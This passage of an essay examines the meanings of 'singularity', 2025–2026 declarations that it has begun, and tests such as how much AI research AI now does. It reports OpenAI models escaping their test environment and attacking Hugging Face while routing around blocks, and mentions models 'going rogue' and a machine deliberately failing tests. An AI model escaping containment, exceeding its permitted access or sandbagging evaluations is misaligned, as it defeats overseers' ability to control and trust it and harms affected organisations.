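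The statement does not use the words "singularity", "superintelligence" or "intelligence explosion", but it fairly clearly relies on a modest form of the AI-based meaning, which requires only rapid acceleration and not a mind far beyond ours. Its request would still make sense if brain implants never worked or if progress in most other technologies levelled off. But if automated research turned out not to speed up AI, there would be much less need for special tools to pace it.

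The companies' endorsements support this reading. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wrote that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" to an intelligence explosion, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Other supporters had reasons that don't depend on a runaway process. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that safety work may not keep up with new models, which arrive every few weeks. Axios quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a slower pace might give "enough time for society to harden" around AI's new abilities. Altman's reason is closer to the general sense, because it concerns how quickly society can adapt and would apply equally to any powerful technology that spread too fast.

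Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the statement blurs two dangers. The signatories want time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that the public will read this as AI systems that break into other companies, while many signatories mean machines that increase their own intelligence and replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but says the ambiguity is deliberate and correct because it lets people sign without first agreeing on how bad things could get.

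The ambiguity would be a fault if the signatories used the smaller danger to win support for a measure that only the larger one could justify. It does little harm to the present request, because tools for slowing down would be worth having in either case, but it will matter more if someone proposes to use them. A few months' delay might be enough to fix a security problem, but Soares doubts that security measures and oversight would help once recursive self-improvement had properly begun.

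The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies take rapid acceleration seriously, but weaker evidence that it will happen. By one count, about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. But the signatories included several co-founders and chief scientists, who know more than outsiders about how far research has been automated.

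The statement requires neither of Danaher's two darker theses. The signatories write that AI could help to create a dramatically better future, so they don't assume that it will be unfriendly. They also ask for a way to slow down, which would be pointless if they believed an unfriendly superintelligence was unavoidable. Their request differs greatly from Joy's relinquishment, because it doesn't cover genetics or nanotechnology and most of the signatories intend to keep building AI. Asilomar is a closer precedent, although the biologists did stop some experiments.

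In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter to the companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their remedy is nearly the same as in "Pacing the Frontier", but they start from AI systems that had already misbehaved. They write that if researchers cannot reliably stop their models from "going rogue", much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk. That argument would hold even if no AI ever improved another, so it doesn't depend on a singularity in the AI-based sense.

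## How could anyone tell whether a singularity has begun?

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Checking such an announcement requires knowing what the world would look like if it were false, which depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. The table gives an observable test for each meaning and the earliest time anyone could know the result.

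| Meaning | What someone would observe | Earliest time to know |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists | One machine far outdoes the best people in practically every field | At once |
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems do the research, and each doubling in ability takes less time than the last | After several doublings |
| Post-human singularity | Healthy people with implants, or copied brains, think far better than anyone else | At once |
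| Prediction horizon | Forecasts of a kind that used to succeed now fail | When the forecasts fall due |
| General sense | People live differently and cannot go back | Only afterwards |
| Finite-time singularity | A quantity reaches infinity | Never |

A machine that far outdid everyone would be easy to recognize, unless it deliberately failed the tests. An intelligence explosion would take longer to confirm, because a single fast improvement could be luck. Observers would need to see several doublings in a row, each faster than the last, and rule out other causes. For example, a company that hires researchers and buys chips at a growing rate may see its AI improve faster, even if the AI contributes nothing to the work.

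In the general sense of the term, nobody can test whether a singularity has begun until afterwards, because whether a change is reversible depends on what people can do later. So anyone who says that technology has already changed life irreversibly is predicting that people will never be able to undo the change.

A prediction horizon also shows up late, but people can look for one. Suppose the members of a forecasting club write down a hundred predictions about technology every January and check them in December. If 80 usually come true, and over a few years the number falls to 70, 60 and then 50, the members are losing their ability to predict technology a year ahead. The predictions would have to stay equally hard, because safer ones could hide the decline.

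### The declarations

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". By the stricter tests, however, his essay contains evidence that a singularity had not begun. He wrote that humanity was only "close to building digital superintelligence", and he called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

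Altman describes fast progress, already under way, along "one smooth curve" on which "wonders become routine" and people still swim in lakes. Eden and colleagues require a discontinuity as well as acceleration, and Altman describes only the acceleration. He does expect the gradual changes to amount to "something big" when people look back in a few decades. His account therefore best fits the general sense of the term, which is the one sense that nobody can test yet.

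His "event horizon" can't be a prediction horizon, because a forecast he made from beyond the supposed horizon came true in about a year. In the same essay, he predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could work out new insights. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026 mathematicians checked a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been an open problem for decades. Someone had found the counterexample with the help of an Anthropic model.

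On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said more bluntly, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that under Altman's gradual version, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That would make his claim very hard to refute.

Elon Musk has announced the singularity at least three times. In January 2026 he wrote that people had entered it and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reports. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". This was three days before the podcast came out, although some reports describe the post as agreement with Altman. Musk did not make clear in either post which meaning he had in mind.

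His third announcement, on 22 November, is more definite. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* quotes him as saying "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". This claim relies on the AI-based meaning, or at least its first half. Musk didn't name the machine, but he was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof was still unverified, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even a correct proof would show extraordinary ability in only one field, and it would be the joint work of a person and a machine.

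The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is good evidence against the claim that a superintelligence exists, since a superintelligence should do well in practically every field. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a machine could be very good at designing AI and still be unable to drive.

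On the same day as Musk's post, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", but he described automated AI research and recursive self-improvement as things upcoming models might achieve. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had been even more cautious in May 2026, when he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His remark implies only that he believes a singularity lies ahead.

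Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, give the most exact date. In their August letter to investors, quoted in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), they wrote that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". As evidence, Stripe reported that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, its largest jump ever, and that the number of companies set up through one of its products more than doubled.

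These figures are good evidence of a boom in new businesses. But an AI tool that made it easier to work alone would produce the same boom, and American census data fit this explanation. Since 2025 the number of one-person firms has risen by 20%, while the formation of larger ones has stayed roughly flat. Only later figures can show whether Stripe saw a single jump to a higher level or growth that keeps speeding up.

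Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers in Bangkok on 17 October that "The singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. In his newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) referred more mildly to "the early stages of the singularity". Kahn reports that Clark, following Vinge, defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to match. Clark described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI.

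Clark said he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", which suggests he thinks most of the acceleration has yet to happen. He also presented an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which annual American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9% a year, which would be exceptionally fast for a rich country but is less than half the rate Nordhaus requires for an economic singularity.

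### The replies

When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether the singularity had arrived, he answered "No, and nor does Altman", meaning that Altman doesn't believe it either, according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*. Shivam explains that a month earlier, Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell's argument works if Altman meant the AI-based singularity, but Altman's forecast and declaration are consistent if he meant the gentle kind.

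Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right by Good's and Vinge's definitions. But Davidson and his co-author define their singularity hypothesis as a period of rapid progress that AI helps to bring about, so they would have to disagree. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined the word, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His complaint is fair to Musk but less fair to Altman, who had written an essay describing what he meant.

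Bostrom compared the start of a singularity to falling into a black hole, because someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing special at the time and can never return. People could likewise miss the start of a singularity, though they might still be able to work out that it had happened. An astronaut who knows a black hole's mass can calculate where its horizon lies, but nobody has an equivalent equation for the singularity.

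Even an astronaut falling into a black hole has to assume something about the future to say whether she has crossed the horizon. Physicists define the horizon by whether light will ever escape, which depends partly on what falls in later. Whether a change in human life is irreversible likewise depends on everything people might later do to undo it.

Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work. He compared them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports a similar view among the university's academics, that AI cannot yet learn as it works or make itself smarter.

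Continual learning may not be necessary, though. Good considered both a machine that rebuilds itself and one that builds a successor. A model that forgot everything each evening could still help build a successor if its notes and designs were kept.

James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He cited July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". After escaping their test environment, OpenAI's models had taken about 17,600 actions over several days, changing tactics whenever something blocked them. OpenAI did not identify its own agent until days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

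Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thinks escape is only half of the test. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, which he says "didn't happen at all". The models were trying to do well at a task people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is close to Roden's account of when a being becomes posthuman, which also requires independence. Neither test requires an AI to improve itself, and a computer virus can also escape its author's control, so the attack is little evidence of an intelligence explosion.

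Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to comparing machines with people. They argue that there is "no single ladder" of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no clear point at which AI becomes "more intelligent than people". But the test for an explosion doesn't need one, because it could measure a single ability, such as skill at AI research.

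### How much AI research does AI do?

TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity has begun. Both use recursive self-improvement as the test, but they disagree about the result. The writer and investor Steven Boykey Sidley said that the singularity has started because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude, with people only "at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, doesn't think it has. Since they agree on the test, measurements could in principle settle their disagreement.

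Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its products and systems. The resulting speed-up may be far less than fivefold, because writing code is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose it takes half of her time and Claude does 80% of it instantly. Her work then takes 60% as long as before, so she gets through about 1.7 times as much. Even if Claude instantly wrote all of her code, she would only double her output.

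Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research Claude leads rather than assists. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company's own models made these ratings, which may be biased in Claude's favor, though a constant bias would not explain the steep rise. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with the 26% estimate, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

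AI does best where someone has already decided what counts as success. In an internal Anthropic test of making training code run faster, the company's Mythos Preview model achieved an average speed-up of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In an AI safety experiment, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best available one, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models are still much worse at choosing goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

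Choosing goals is harder to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, describes TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of judgement in AI safety research. With a shortcut removed, newer models score lower than older ones, and some score below chance. A model that guessed at random would score at about chance, so a lower score suggests that the model consistently disagrees with the answer key. Mowshowitz suggests that some of the "right" answers may be opinions. The result is only weak evidence that the models' judgement is getting worse, and it shows how hard research judgement is to test.

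Two other measures have grown roughly as they would in an explosion. One is the research organization METR's estimate of the length of task that an AI agent completes at least half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours in early 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every three months on average. But an explosion requires doubling times to get shorter, and two data points cannot show whether they did.

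The intervals between Anthropic's major models got shorter, from 444 days to 186 and then 73. Each drop was about 60%, and another would have made the next interval about 29 days. The average during 2026 has been roughly 60 days, so the shrinking has slowed. Companies also decide what counts as a new model, and a model that comes out sooner may be a smaller improvement.

A cleaner experiment would hold the number of researchers and chips constant for a year and test whether progress still sped up, but companies competing with others have little reason to try it.

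### Would people know if they had merged with machines?

Judged by brain implants, the post-human singularity has not begun. Implants so far carry signals for speech and movement out of the brain, and none makes a healthy person think better. Kurzweil would now put the question differently, since in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he describes putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". If building AI already counts as human expansion, humans can merge with machines without implants. But writing might then count too, because people have been putting language into clay and paper for thousands of years.

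Even if implants worked perfectly, the person who received them might not survive the change. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that after too many changes the person who remains may not be the one who started, and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Asking the enhanced person would not settle the question, because the new person would have the old one's memories and would sincerely report having survived. An observer could therefore confirm that enhanced people existed without knowing whether any of the original people had survived.

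Copies made from personal records have the same problem. Kurzweil expects increasingly realistic simulations of particular people by the end of this decade, drawing on the messages, photographs and videos that people leave online, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. If a dead man's friends could not tell such a copy from him, it would have passed a test of imitation, but it would not be a brain emulation and might think no better than he did.

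### What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, a Bulgarian report on Altman's remark, cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 specialists. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption.

In the same survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the framing of the question, and that neither date is very reliable.

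Another question was closer to Good's idea. It described a loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up technology, including AI, and makes progress more than ten times faster within five years. More than half of respondents thought this argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the question begins with AI already doing nearly all the research, so someone could accept the argument without expecting the loop to happen before 2100. The question also doesn't mention superintelligence, and a vast number of AI workers of ordinary ability, as in Ord's "labour explosion", would be enough to drive the loop.

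The forecasting platform Metaculus uses more concrete conditions in one of its best-known questions, which is about when the first general AI system will appear. A single system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and write working programs. These conditions make the question easier to settle, but they describe a different event from a singularity. A system could meet them all without ever improving AI, and a system that automated AI research would not count if it couldn't assemble the car.

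### Vinge's signs

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected that as the singularity approached, people would notice automation replacing higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. The first symptom is partly visible in programming, though Marcus says that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly rehire people. The second closely resembles Altman's remark that wonders become routine. It is also very hard to measure, and Vinge admitted that his own impression of it might come from losing his imagination as he got older.

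In his 2005 talk, Vinge also named two signs that a singularity was not going to happen: large software projects that keep failing, and demand for hardware that doesn't keep up with improvements in chips. Demand for hardware is clearly keeping up in 2026, when companies are building data centres as fast as they can to run AI. Software is harder to judge. In November 2026 Mowshowitz described a rise in system failures, many of them caused by AI overloading a system or by engineers having to patch it in a hurry. Vinge had in mind software that fails because people can't manage its complexity, whereas these failures came partly from AI's own progress.

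*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) revisits the routes to a singularity that Vinge described in 1993 and adds a "digital Gaia", in which tiny processors spread throughout the world act together as a superhuman mind. The first signs of each route would appear in a different place. Most of the declarations of 2025 and 2026 concern AI alone. Alpöge's work with Claude, if the proof holds, would better fit the route in which people and computers become superhuman together. Someone who watched only the AI companies could miss a singularity that arrived by another route.

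The same essay describes a case in which signs would be of little use. In a passage Gizmodo quotes, one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge based this possibility partly on malicious programs such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and partly on how much faster early humans changed the world than other animals could. He had written in 1993 that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

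In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and he kept the dates from his 1993 essay, which end in 2030. The coding figures, task lengths and surveys of 2026 might look exactly as they do now even if an experiment in 2029 were to transform the world within hours.
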